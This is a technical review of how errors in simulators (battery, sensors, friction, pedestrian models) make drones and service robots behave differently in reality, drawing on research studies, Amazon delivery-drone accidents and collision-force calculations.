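Battery voltage limits the thrust available in an emergency. The voltage sags when the motors draw a heavy current and as the battery empties. A motor's top speed is roughly proportional to voltage, and thrust is roughly proportional to the square of speed, so a 10% drop in voltage removes about 19% of the maximum thrust. A heavily loaded drone that could lift 1.2 times its weight on a fresh battery can then lift only 0.97 times its weight, so it sinks even at full power. A simulator that starts every run with a full battery, or lets the motors deliver full thrust until the charge reaches zero, will never show this failure.

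A drone can also take off with too little charge. In November 2023 an Amazon MK27-2 delivery drone lost all power and hit the ground. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023) lists the probable cause as the operator's use of an insufficiently charged battery. That is a human mistake rather than a simulator error, but a developer could still simulate flights with an undercharged battery and check that the software prevents takeoff.

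### Position errors and thin obstacles

A drone with a wrong position estimate can fly into something while its log shows it exactly on course. If the estimate is one metre to the left of the drone's true position, the software will steer the drone one metre too far to the right. Only a measurement from outside the drone can reveal the error. A simulator that gives the software the true position leaves this error out of the test, and one that adds random errors to each reading may still miss it. Random errors tend to average out, whereas a satellite signal that reflects off a building can shift the estimate in the same direction for many seconds.

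Wires are hard to detect because they are so thin. The lidar in the forest experiment described below measured distances in a flat ring around the drone, one every 0.225 degrees, out to 16 m. At that range, neighbouring laser beams are 6.3 cm apart, so a twig or cable 1 cm thick can fit between them. One sweep is certain to hit such an object only within about 2.5 m, which would give a drone flying at 5 m/s half a second to react.

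Even that calculation assumes an upright twig. This kind of sensor cannot detect, at any distance, a horizontal cable that hangs above or below the plane of its laser. Cameras also cover the space above and below that plane, but a 1 cm cable 10 m away can be narrower than one pixel and may blend into the background. A useful simulated test therefore needs a sensor model with the real spacing of beams or pixels, and cables of realistic thickness, because thickening them so that they show up on the screen gives false confidence.

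### Three comparisons of simulated and real flights

Researchers have flown several controllers developed in simulation on real drones, with very different results. *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) tested a controller designed to keep a drone on course in wind. A conventional controller did most of the flying, and a learned policy could change its horizontal speed commands by up to 1 m/s in each direction, twice a second. The researchers trained the policy in simulation with randomly chosen winds and turbulence.

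They then made five flights with a real eight-propeller drone that weighed about 10 kg, four on a short E-shaped route and one on a longer route. To match that day's wind in the simulator, they let the drone hold its height but not its position, and used its drift speed as the wind speed. They put that wind into the simulator, added turbulence and flew the same routes there.

| Flights | Average distance off course | Greatest distance off course | Time more than 2 m off course |
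|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Short route, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Long route, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |
| Long route, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |

The real drone strayed about 2.4 times as far as the simulated one on average. Whether that was dangerous depends on the space available. No flight went more than 5 m off course, although the longest flight came within 2 cm of that. In a corridor with only 2 m on each side, the simulator would have made the short route look safer than it was.

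Much of the mismatch came from the heading setting. The simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real drone's autopilot turned it to face the next waypoint. When Coursey and colleagues trained a neural network on the simulated measurements and applied it to the real ones, the network's errors were largest when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one. This is good evidence that the headings differed, but weaker evidence that the difference caused the drone to stray, because the real autopilot also used somewhat different control software and the researchers made no flights with the heading fixed. The estimated winds were only about 1 m/s on the short route shown in the paper and 4 m/s on the long one, so the results provide little evidence about strong wind.

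In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning*, Miera, Szolc and Kryjak (2023) trained a policy to fly a drone 30 m through a forest using only lidar distances. Their best policy avoided every tree in 91 of 100 simulated flights. In 25 real flights, it avoided every tree in 13, hit a tree but carried on in 7, and hit a tree and stopped in 5. The researchers count the first two groups as successes, for a total of 20. But a simulated flight counted as a success only if the drone hit nothing, and by that standard the success rate fell from 91% in simulation to 52% in reality. Twenty-five flights is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large drop.

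In the simulator, every tree was a perfect circle on a flat map. The researchers chose a part of the forest with few low branches, but real trees still have irregular outlines. The simulated drone's motion was also very simple, and they adjusted it to match a second simulator instead of the real drone. The real drone had a heavy wooden frame and little thrust to spare, so it may have dodged more slowly than the simulated one.

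The scoring used in training may have made the problem worse. It rewarded forward speed and penalised the drone for flying near a tree only when the gap was under 15 cm. A policy could pass every simulated trunk at 20 cm without penalty, but in a real forest a short branch or a small position error would use up that gap. A developer who knows that the simulated trees are too neat can require a larger gap during training.

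Simulation matched reality much more closely in an indoor competition. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams wrote software in simulation to steer a palm-sized drone through a series of gates. Before the contest, the organisers checked their simulator with seven controllers of their own, flying each one 30 times on real drones. The real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 cm on average, over lengths ranging from less than 2 m to more than 10 m.

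The drone was a Crazyflie, which weighs about 27 g and belongs to a class that Zango and Lan consider especially hard to simulate. But the competition removed many of the usual difficulties. The drone flew indoors, away from wind, and the simulator ran important parts of its real onboard software, including the parts that limit or alter commands. A camera system tracked the drone and measured where each obstacle stood, so the drone did not have to recognise anything. In the forest, the policy had to find each tree with the drone's own sensor. This difference in sensing probably explains more of the contrast than the physics of flight does, although the experiments differed in too many ways to prove it. They also measured different things, and a 5 cm error that is harmless in open space can cause a crash at the edge of a gate.

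Even indoors, simulation and reality matched less closely for the teams' own software. The finalist with the closest match still had typical errors of 21 cm and 19 cm in the two horizontal directions. Another team's real drone fell a few seconds behind its simulated one.

The closest-matching finalist did best in the harder simulated rounds but dropped to third of the three finalists in the real one. The team suspected that it had also lost time because calculation and radio delays kept its controller from running at the intended rate. The controller recalculated the best path as the drone flew, and the simulator set no hard limit on how long that could take. The organisers plan to enforce time limits inside the simulator, which would expose this fault before anyone flies a drone.

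None of these studies identified badly modelled airflow as the main problem, but none tested strong wind. A heading setting, oversimplified trees and unlimited calculation time are easier to correct than a model of turbulence, so developers should check these first. Aerodynamics matter more at racing speeds, and some teams have used data from real flights to learn corrections for their simulators.

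### Building simulated tests from recorded flights

A recorded flight shows that a drone coped with one arrangement of obstacles, but not what would have happened if one of them had stood three metres to the left. In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) developed Surrealist, a program that rebuilds a real flight in simulation and then looks for dangerous variations.

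To rebuild a flight, Surrealist starts with a rough guess at an obstacle's size, position and angle, runs the simulation and measures how far the simulated path is from the recorded one. It then changes one property at a time. If moving the obstacle one way brings the paths closer, the program keeps moving it that way and eventually takes larger steps. If neither direction helps, it halves the step and tries again. It simulates each version of the obstacle several times because the drone doesn't fly exactly the same path every time.

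MazraehKhatiri tested this on a real flight around a large cargo container in an empty car park, running the search ten times from each of two starting guesses. The mismatch was measured partly by the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, which is roughly the length of the shortest leash that could connect two walkers as each follows one of the paths without turning back. This distance fell from 6.87 m to 1.14 m for the first guess and from 2.25 m to 1.05 m for the second. On another measure of path similarity, the remaining mismatch was close to the variation between repeated runs of the same simulation, which left little room for improvement.

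The ten searches produced similar flights with different obstacles, so the program had found arrangements that reproduced the drone's behaviour but did not necessarily match the real scene. An error in the simulated drone might even have cancelled out an error in the obstacle, and those errors would no longer cancel out in a new test. A developer who knows the real container's size can set the simulated container to that size and check whether the paths still match.

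The second stage reverses the aim and searches for obstacles that bring the drone close to a collision. Its score combines the drone's distance from all the obstacles with its smallest distance from any one of them, which gets extra weight. For this experiment, MazraehKhatiri replaced the rebuilt car-park flight with a safe simulated flight past one building-sized obstacle, and let the program move a second obstacle.

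At first the drone stayed at least 3.36 m away from the obstacles. After an average of 37 trials, the program found arrangements that made the drone hesitate and take a different path on each run. On average, it crashed in 25% of these runs and came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 84%. Each trial consisted of ten simulated flights and took about six and a half minutes, so a typical search took around four hours. An engineer placing obstacles by hand could easily miss such an arrangement, and a single run might have ended safely.

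These crashes were simulated and some could be false alarms, so a developer should repeat the most serious ones with the real drone, perhaps with virtual or soft obstacles. The search also can't find dangers outside the changes it is allowed to make. Surrealist moved its boxes and cylinders only horizontally, so it would not have tested a cable hanging over a garden.

MazraehKhatiri's tools later became the basis of an international competition, which attracted 11 new test-generating programs in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 competition scored programs on both the failures they found and the variety of their tests, because developers learn little more from twenty versions of the same crash than from one.

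### Amazon's delivery-drone accidents

Amazon's MK30 drone takes off and lands on six propellers and flies on wings in between. It has had several accidents since 2024. Neither the official findings nor the news accounts below attribute any of these accidents to a simulator, so the accidents show only which conditions the drones or their operators handled badly.

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and was returning to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

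The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, traced the loss of power to a wrong altitude indication that came from a recent software update, according to a copy of the record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Nobody was hurt.

Accounts of the weather conflict. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain. DroneDJ (2025), drawing on that report, explains that the update had made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and that in rain the sensors falsely indicated the drones were on the ground. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that no rain fell in the area that day, according to the NTSB's final report. RecallCheck's copy lists "VMC", meaning visibility was good enough to fly by sight, but this does not settle the question because light rain can fall in good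 visibility.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the fault, because simulating how raindrops affect the lidar would help only if it was raining. But a developer can test the most dangerous step without knowing the answer, by feeding the flight software a false reading of zero height while the simulated drone is 60 m up and checking whether the motors stop. The software should reject the reading, because no drone can descend 60 m in an instant.

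Bloomberg reported that Amazon had removed backup sensors called squat switches before the crashes. A squat switch closes when an aircraft's weight presses it against the ground, so it can reveal a faulty lidar reading. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had replicated the switches' function in another way, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*. A replacement gives the same protection only if it does not rely on the lidar's altitude reading. The NTSB's stated cause does not mention the switches.

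Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 but said that the crashes were not the main reason. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the company had found that dust disturbed the MK30's altitude sensors in Arizona, where the drones encountered more dust than in Texas. Amazon checked its changes in more than 5,000 test flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorised the changes. A simulator based only on flights in Texas could easily have included too little dust.

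Two other accidents happened during emergency tests. In September 2024, two MK30s collided in mid-air while Amazon was testing how they coped with a failed engine. DroneDJ attributes the collision to operator error. In February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30's emergency landing by placing a cart in the delivery area while an employee flew another drone above it. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the result as a collision and lists substantial damage to the MK30 and no injuries. A mixed-reality test with a virtual second drone would avoid the risk of such a collision.

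The next collisions happened during commercial service on 1 October 2025, when two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane operator felt the first impact and was looking into it when the second drone struck. FLYING reports that both batteries caught fire. The planned flight altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane's boom could reach about 300 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of the agency's investigations, lists no injuries.

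In both Pendleton and Tolleson, a second drone repeated the first one's accident within minutes. Drones that run the same software in the same conditions are likely to make the same mistake, so a developer who treats each flight as independent will underestimate the chance of several crashes at once. Simulated neighbourhoods also need temporary structures, such as the crane, that are missing from the drone's map.

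On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, hit a cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. Amazon described it as a "thin, overhead internet cable", according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The drone damaged its propellers but made a controlled emergency landing, and nobody was hurt. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB considered the event too minor to investigate.

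The drone had already descended to drop the package, which it normally does from about 13 feet, so it had probably passed the cable once without touching it. A simulated test should therefore include the descent, the drop and the climb in one run, with enough wind and position error that the drone leaves by a slightly different path than it took in.

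## Finding which simulator errors make a service robot dangerous

Service robots clean floors, carry parcels and hospital supplies, and fetch or tidy things in people's homes. Most move at walking pace or slower, and a robot on wheels can usually stop when something goes wrong. But they work within arm's reach of people, many have to touch things as part of their work, and some walk on two or four legs. Simulator errors that hardly matter for a car or a drone, such as the wrong friction between a rubber fingertip and a wet glass, can make a service robot unsafe.

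### Floors, grips and motors

A simulator in which every floor is dry will not show that a slippery floor lengthens a wheeled robot's braking distance and can make a walking robot fall. A wheeled robot moving at 1 m/s needs about 8 cm to brake on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and 17 cm if the coefficient is 0.3. A walking robot may fall on the second floor, because its foot slips when the tangent of the leg's angle from the vertical exceeds the friction coefficient. At 20 degrees the tangent is 0.36, so the robot walks normally on the first floor but slips on the second.

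Grip also determines whether a robot hand can hold something. Two fingers squeezing an object from opposite sides can support a weight of up to twice the grip times the squeezing force. To lift a half-kilogram glass, each finger must squeeze with at least 4.9 N if the grip is 0.5, or 12.3 N if the glass is wet and the grip drops to 0.2. A policy that learned to use 6 N in a dry simulated kitchen will drop the wet glass. A policy that always squeezes harder could crush a paper cup.

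Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by treating contact as if it happened at single points, or as if small springs and dampers separated the surfaces. These shortcuts can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that hold only in the simulator. Most robot simulators also assume that objects are perfectly rigid, which poorly describes bed linen, charging cables, food or the edge of a rug. A cleaning robot trained only with rigid obstacles has had no chance to learn that a cable can wind around a brush.

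Simulators also often leave out the limits of real motors and gears. As in drones, a robot's motors lag behind their commands and weaken as the battery voltage drops, and its joints have slack in their gears. Suppose a humanoid's knee needs a torque (turning force) of 100 N·m to catch a stumble, and the motor can deliver 120 N·m on a full battery. After a 20% drop in voltage, it can deliver only 96 N·m, so the robot falls. Learned actuator models, which are trained on recordings of a real motor, can reproduce some of these effects.

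Some training software leaves out the motors. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) adapted a published system for training navigation policies to two robots made by the German company Idealworks. The original software moved the simulated robot by changing its position directly, so they had to add controllers that obeyed physics.

Real robots also have safety functions that their simulated versions lack. Aljalbout and colleagues mention virtual walls that the robot may not cross and routines that gradually stop it when its radio link fails. Such a stop is usually harmless for a wheeled robot. But a two-legged robot needs working motors to stay upright and falls if their power is cut, so a developer should simulate the emergency stop as well as the walking.

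Unusual starting positions can also be dangerous if the simulation left them out. Suppose every simulated run began with a humanoid's feet on the floor, and a technician then switches on its balancing policy while the robot hangs from a hoist. The legs push against nothing, so the body doesn't respond as it did in simulation, and the policy may command larger and larger movements close to the technician.

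### What depth sensors miss

Many service robots find obstacles with depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, often with infrared light. Glass lets most of that light through, and a very dark floor absorbs it. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated depth cameras usually give ideal measurements, often without the interference and missing patches that real cameras produce.

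When part of the depth image is missing, the software has to treat it as either empty or blocked. If it treats it as empty, the robot can drive into a glass door. If it treats it as blocked, the robot may stop at the edge of a black carpet. Neither fault appears in a simulator whose depth camera always returns a reading, and a developer who fixes the glass door problem by trial and error on the real robot may well create the carpet problem. Many robot vacuum cleaners have a related problem with the downward-facing sensors that detect stairs, since a dark rug that reflects too little light looks like a drop.

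The lidar's height also matters, because lidars on small robots often scan a single flat plane 10 to 20 cm above the floor, where they detect only a table's four thin legs or a person's two moving shins. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* that a shoe extends 20 to 30 cm in front of the ankle, below the laser, so the robot can run over someone's toes while its lidar detects no obstacle.

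Researchers built a simulator in which people have separate legs and feet, and used it to train two neural networks of the same type. One trained with realistic legs, and the other with each person represented as a disc, the usual simplification. In simulated tests with realistic legs, the disc-trained network collided with people or obstacles in 24.5% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the leg-trained network. The tests used the same leg model that the leg-trained network had trained on, which favours that network. The researchers also ran the leg-trained network on a small real robot among people indoors, and report that it moved smoothly.

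### The robots that learned to slide along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known example of a navigation policy exploiting its simulator. The researchers, at Facebook AI Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked whether a policy that outperforms another in simulation also does so on a real robot. They used Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used in a 2019 public competition.

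The robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room. At each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers trained nine policies in simulation, varying the sensors and the simulator settings. They then placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m room in three arrangements and scanned each one in 3D to create a matching simulated room. Each policy made the same five trips three times in each arrangement, in both the real room and its simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

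To compare the results, they defined the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient*, or SRCC. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² ]

This is the Pearson correlation coefficient. It is close to 1 if policies that score above average in simulation also score proportionately above average in reality. It is near 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones, and negative if policies that do better in simulation tend to do worse in reality.

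With the competition's settings, the coefficient for success rate was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The researchers traced much of the problem to the way the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, as characters do in many video games. The policies had learned to drive into obstacles at an angle and slide round corners, but the real robot had bump sensors that made it stop on contact. Habitat also measured the distance travelled in each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall.

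Kadian and colleagues then adjusted the simulator used for testing, without retraining the policies. They tried it with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match came with sliding off and no movement error.

| Measure | Competition settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
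| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Path efficiency here is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero if the run failed. The wrong-order pairs are those in which one policy was more efficient in simulation and the other was more efficient in reality.

The improvement is large, but the researchers chose the settings that best fitted these nine policies in this one room, so the coefficient would probably be lower for new policies elsewhere. The finding about movement error is odd because real robots do move imprecisely. The researchers suggest that their model of that imprecision was wrong. The coefficient also depended on the quality of the scan, falling by 23% when 5% of the triangles that made up the simulated room were deleted.

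The paper says that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but its averages show a less severe failure. The three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 for path efficiency in the real room, while the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. Sliding mainly made the simulator's predictions less accurate. Two of the three policies had scored 0.80 in the competition's simulator, so a developer who trusted that score would have expected the robot to perform much better than it did.

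Simulated scores can be wrong even when the SRCC is high. If every policy did exactly half as well in reality as in simulation, the SRCC would still be 1. A high SRCC helps a developer choose between policies, but it can't show that the chosen one is safe.

### Navigation and manipulation since 2025

Later studies mostly confirm that a simulator predicts real results better when it closely copies the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared results for real robot arms and fingers with those from a general-purpose set of simulated tasks and found a correlation (SRCC) of −0.475. The SRCC rose to 0.895 with simulations built to resemble the real experiments.

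Robots still navigate less successfully in the real world than in simulation. Abi Hana and colleagues tested their policies on a warehouse robot in an Idealworks test building and in a digital replica of the building. In the scenarios they ran in both places, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 72.0% of trials in the replica and 54.8% in the building. Across four real scenarios, further training in the replica with more photorealistic images raised success from 65.3% to 91.7%, still 8.3 points below Idealworks's conventional navigation software. The researchers work for Idealworks and NVIDIA, which make the robot and the training system, so an independent test would be useful.

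Simulated training can still be useful despite that drop. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy trained in a simulator beat the same policy trained on real data by 31 percentage points on a real wheeled robot. In *RVN-Bench* (2026), a policy trained on 828 hours of simulated driving reached its goal in 60% of real indoor trials, and adding 54 hours of real recordings raised this to 75%. Both results suggest that a lot of imperfect data can be more useful than a little real data.

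Studies of manipulation, meaning work with arms and hands, often find the opposite gap, with robots doing worse in simulation than in reality. *DREAM* (2026) found simulated success rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones, with one exception. *X2Real* (2026) copied eight tabletop tasks into simulation and found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on the five easier ones. With the three tasks that needed precision, the correlation fell to 0.74.

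| Test | Policy trained on | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abi Hana and colleagues, warehouse navigation | Simulation | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| *GSWorld*, first policy | Real data | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| *GSWorld*, second policy | Real data | 43.5% | 55.0% |
| *X2Real*, spoon into bowl | Real data | 80% | 100% |
| *X2Real*, glasses onto shelf | Real data | 0% | 70% |

In each row, the policy did better in the kind of world it was trained in. This plausibly explains the direction of the gap, since simulated images are new to a policy trained only on real ones. But the pattern doesn't always hold. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which used a neural network as the simulator, found that policies that imitate demonstrations scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality.

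The recordings from *X2Real* also show how a good success rate can hide a mismatch. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try. The simulated one typically needed several attempts, as many as ten in one run, but still counted as successful. Failed attempts mattered more with spectacles, because in the simulator they could fold the legs, and the policy had never seen folded spectacles. A developer who compared both the number of attempts and the final result would have noticed the problem on the easier spoon task.

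These high correlations come mostly from rigid objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking things up, based on 752 real trials, but it has fewer real trials of opening and closing things, and its results for those are less certain. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) simulated packing a soft toy and threading a rope. Its simulator was generally right about whether a policy was getting better or worse during training, but some of its success rates differed from the real ones. With only 16 to 27 trials of each version, part of that difference may be chance.

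### Simulated people who always step aside

A robot can learn to push through a crowd if it trains among simulated pedestrians who yield more readily than real ones, for example by always stepping aside when it comes within 60 cm. Similarly, a car can learn to pull out into small gaps if the simulated drivers always brake.

Suppose the real robot moves at 1 m/s towards someone who is facing away and doesn't hear it. When the robot is 60 cm away, the person should move but doesn't. The robot travels another 30 cm during its 0.3 s reaction time, then brakes at 1.5 m/s². It reaches the person at √(1² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.3), or about 0.3 m/s. With four more centimetres, it would have stopped in time.

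*Prediction-for-CompAction* (2024) simulated a similar situation at a narrow door, where pedestrians had to queue. A robot that counted on the pedestrians to cooperate drove almost straight through the queue and forced them out of its way. They had to make significantly more effort than with a robot that avoided them. The risk of collision was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

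One remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated people during training. Vaglio and colleagues did this so that their policy could not rely on anyone stepping aside, then let the people see the robot during testing. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses the same method to make the robot fully responsible for avoiding people. However, a robot trained this way may wait too long when real people would let it through, like a car trained among drivers who never give way.

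Simulated people who never notice a robot are unrealistic, but realism may be the wrong aim in training. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained policies for motorway driving and for handing over objects, using several models of human behaviour. The models that best resembled recorded human behaviour did not consistently produce the best policies. Some policies did better when trained with a different kind of behaviour from the one they were tested with. The tests were also simulated, so they don't show how the policies would do with real people.

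The choice of simulated pedestrians can change how navigation methods rank in testing. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods among simulated pedestrians, then put the same pedestrians under time pressure. This reversed 8.6% of the comparisons between two methods when they were ranked by the robot's travel time, and 22.4% when they were ranked by how much the robot delayed pedestrians. A developer who measures only the robot's travel time could therefore miss most of the effect. The pedestrians' habits came from a language model's answers to questions about 600 invented people, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real street.

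*Beyond Isolation* (2026) examined how a robot responds when a pedestrian pauses. Human operators made the robot wait correctly in 81.8% of such pauses, while navigation models typically gave up on their target or drove on into the person's space. Testing with simulated pedestrians who never pause would not reveal these failures.

### How hard a slow robot can hit someone

In the example above, the robot was moving at only 0.3 m/s when it reached the person. To estimate the force, treat the person's body as a spring of stiffness k and the robot as a mass m moving at speed v. The spring stops the robot when it has absorbed all the kinetic energy, so ½mv² = ½kx², where x is the distance by which the body gives way. The greatest force is kx, which gives

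F = v × √(m × k)

For a 20 kg robot and a typical chest stiffness of 25,000 N/m, √(m × k) is about 707, so the force is 212 N at 0.3 m/s and 354 N at 0.5 m/s.

The most detailed limits for such contact come from industrial robotics. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, allows 140 N on the chest if the person is trapped and 280 N for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, incorporated that specification and moved its tables of pain thresholds for 29 body regions into an annex that serves as guidance.

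| Speed | Force | Person trapped (140 N) | Person free to recoil (280 N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 212 N | Over the limit | Within the limit |
| 0.5 m/s | 354 N | Over the limit | Over the limit |

The slower collision is therefore acceptable in an open corridor but not against a wall. To stay within 140 N, this robot would have to slow to 0.2 m/s wherever it could trap someone. A simulator that records only "collision" or "no collision" would give the same result for the corridor and the wall.

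Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. In mid-2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a new edition in its final approval phase, to replace the 2014 version. The limits above were written for workplaces, but a home or hospital robot may bump into a toddler or a frail patient.

The formula leaves out several things:

- The person moves. If the chest acts like a free mass of 40 kg, the forces fall to 173 N and 289 N.
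- A robot's effective mass changes. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that the mass a person feels from a robot arm depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow.
- The motors may keep pushing. In this example the force peaks about 44 ms after first contact, so a robot that takes 50 ms to notice the collision can't reduce the peak. It can still decide how long the person stays trapped.
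- The contact may be sharp. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that the standard has force limits for broad contact and pressure limits for edges. A force of 212 N is about 11 N/cm² over an area of 20 cm², but 212 N/cm² on a corner of 1 cm².

The contact force that a simulator calculates may also be unreliable. Developers often choose the stiffness of simulated surfaces to keep the calculation stable. If the simulated person is ten times too stiff, the calculated force is about three times too high. If the simulator leaves out a 20 kg load that the robot is carrying, the real force is 41% higher than predicted.

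If a humanoid 1.3 m tall falls over like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s, twelve times the speed of the faster collision in the table. Simulator errors that cause falls, such as wrong grip or too much motor torque, therefore probably matter more for a humanoid than small errors in walking speed.

### The cost of freezing

A robot can avoid most collisions by stopping whenever a person is near, but then it may never reach its destination. In simulated tests by Vaglio and colleagues, a widely used conventional method collided least often, in 0.9% of runs, but ran out of time in 20.1%. Their own policy collided in 3.3% of runs and ran out of time in only 0.7%. The conventional method also scored twice as well on giving way to people, because the score counted every moment when the robot stood still near someone. The researchers suspect that the robot had sometimes frozen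 instead of giving way.

Suppose a hundred delivery robots each make 20 trips a day, and one trip in a hundred ends with a robot stuck at a kerb or in front of a dark doormat. If each of the 20 daily rescues takes a worker half an hour, the company pays for ten hours of work a day that its simulator didn't predict. A stuck robot can also block a wheelchair user's way or a hospital corridor, so a simulated test should record where the robot stopped and for how long.

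### Why the accident record is thin

Videos of humanoids falling over or thrashing about are easy to find, but they seldom show the cause. The robot may have slipped, lost its radio link, run low on battery or obeyed a mistaken command from a remote operator. Unless an investigation settles the cause, a developer cannot tell from the video which part of a simulator to improve.

The official sources behind the car and drone cases are little help with service robots. NHTSA's recall reports concern motor vehicles and their equipment, and the NTSB investigates delivery-drone crashes because drones are aircraft. OSHA's injury records cover workers. A pedestrian who trips over a delivery robot or a patient knocked down by a hospital robot may appear in none of these records. Even a complete list of injuries would not give an injury rate unless operators also published how many hours their robots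 had worked among people.

Controlled experiments currently explain failures better than public accidents do, because researchers know what the simulator contained and can change one thing at a time. But they provide little evidence of how often service robots hurt people. A company with its own fleet could start collecting that evidence by saving the sensor data from every fall, bump and rescue and replaying the event in its simulator. If the simulated robot has no trouble, the company has found a mismatch worth measuring.

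## Measuring how far simulated results agree with real ones

Replaying an accident in a simulator checks the simulator against one unplanned event. In a *paired test*, developers run the same scenario in simulation and in reality and compare the results. The correlation coefficient used for indoor robots shows whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as in reality. Because a paired test compares individual cases, it can also show which simulated results were wrong.

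### Setting up a paired test

The choice of scenarios largely determines what a paired test can find. As in the stopping-distance example, a developer needs some cases close to the point where a pass turns into a failure, but also ordinary ones, because close calls alone would make the simulator look less accurate than it is in everyday driving. Some cases must also be ones that passed in simulation, because repeating only the simulated failures can reveal false alarms but not real failures that the simulator missed.

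The simulated and real runs have to start with the same software, speed, load and battery charge. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a model car with its simulated twin. They gave the simulated camera the same field of view, height and frame rate as the real one and calibrated the real car's steering. They also recharged the real car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 V, because it drove badly at lower voltages.

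Other road users are harder to match. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) drove a full-size car towards a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. The platform couldn't start itself after a set delay, so someone ran a countdown and started it by hand. The dummy moved at 1 m/s, so starting it half a second late would put it half a metre out of place.

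One remedy is to measure what happened in the real run and simulate it again with the measured values. Fremont and colleagues did this for four of their track runs, after which little of the remaining difference could be due to the dummy being started by hand. The match still wasn't perfect, because the driving software failed to set off from the real car's exact position in the simulated scene and the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.

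Both the real test and the simulated one also need several runs. In one of the track cases, the car's closest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five attempts. Five simulations with identical settings also gave different paths, though these lay closer together than the real ones. The simulator itself was deterministic, so the variation between simulations must have come from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. If two real runs differ from each other as much as they differ from the simulated one, the developer hasn't yet found a mismatch.

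### Comparing signals, paths and verdicts

The simplest method is to compare signals, such as steering commands or distance readings, but these can match even when the vehicle behaves differently. Stocco and colleagues found no significant difference between the steering angles that their neural networks chose in simulation and in reality. Yet the real car kept a different position in its lane and made sharper corrections than the simulated one. The researchers suspect that noisier camera images and the delay between a steering command and the car's response caused these differences.

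To compare whole paths, researchers often use the *Fréchet distance*, the shortest-leash measure that MazraehKhatiri applied to drone flights. For a simulated path A and a real path B, with one walker on each:

F(A, B) = the smallest possible value, over all ways of walking, of the greatest gap between the walkers

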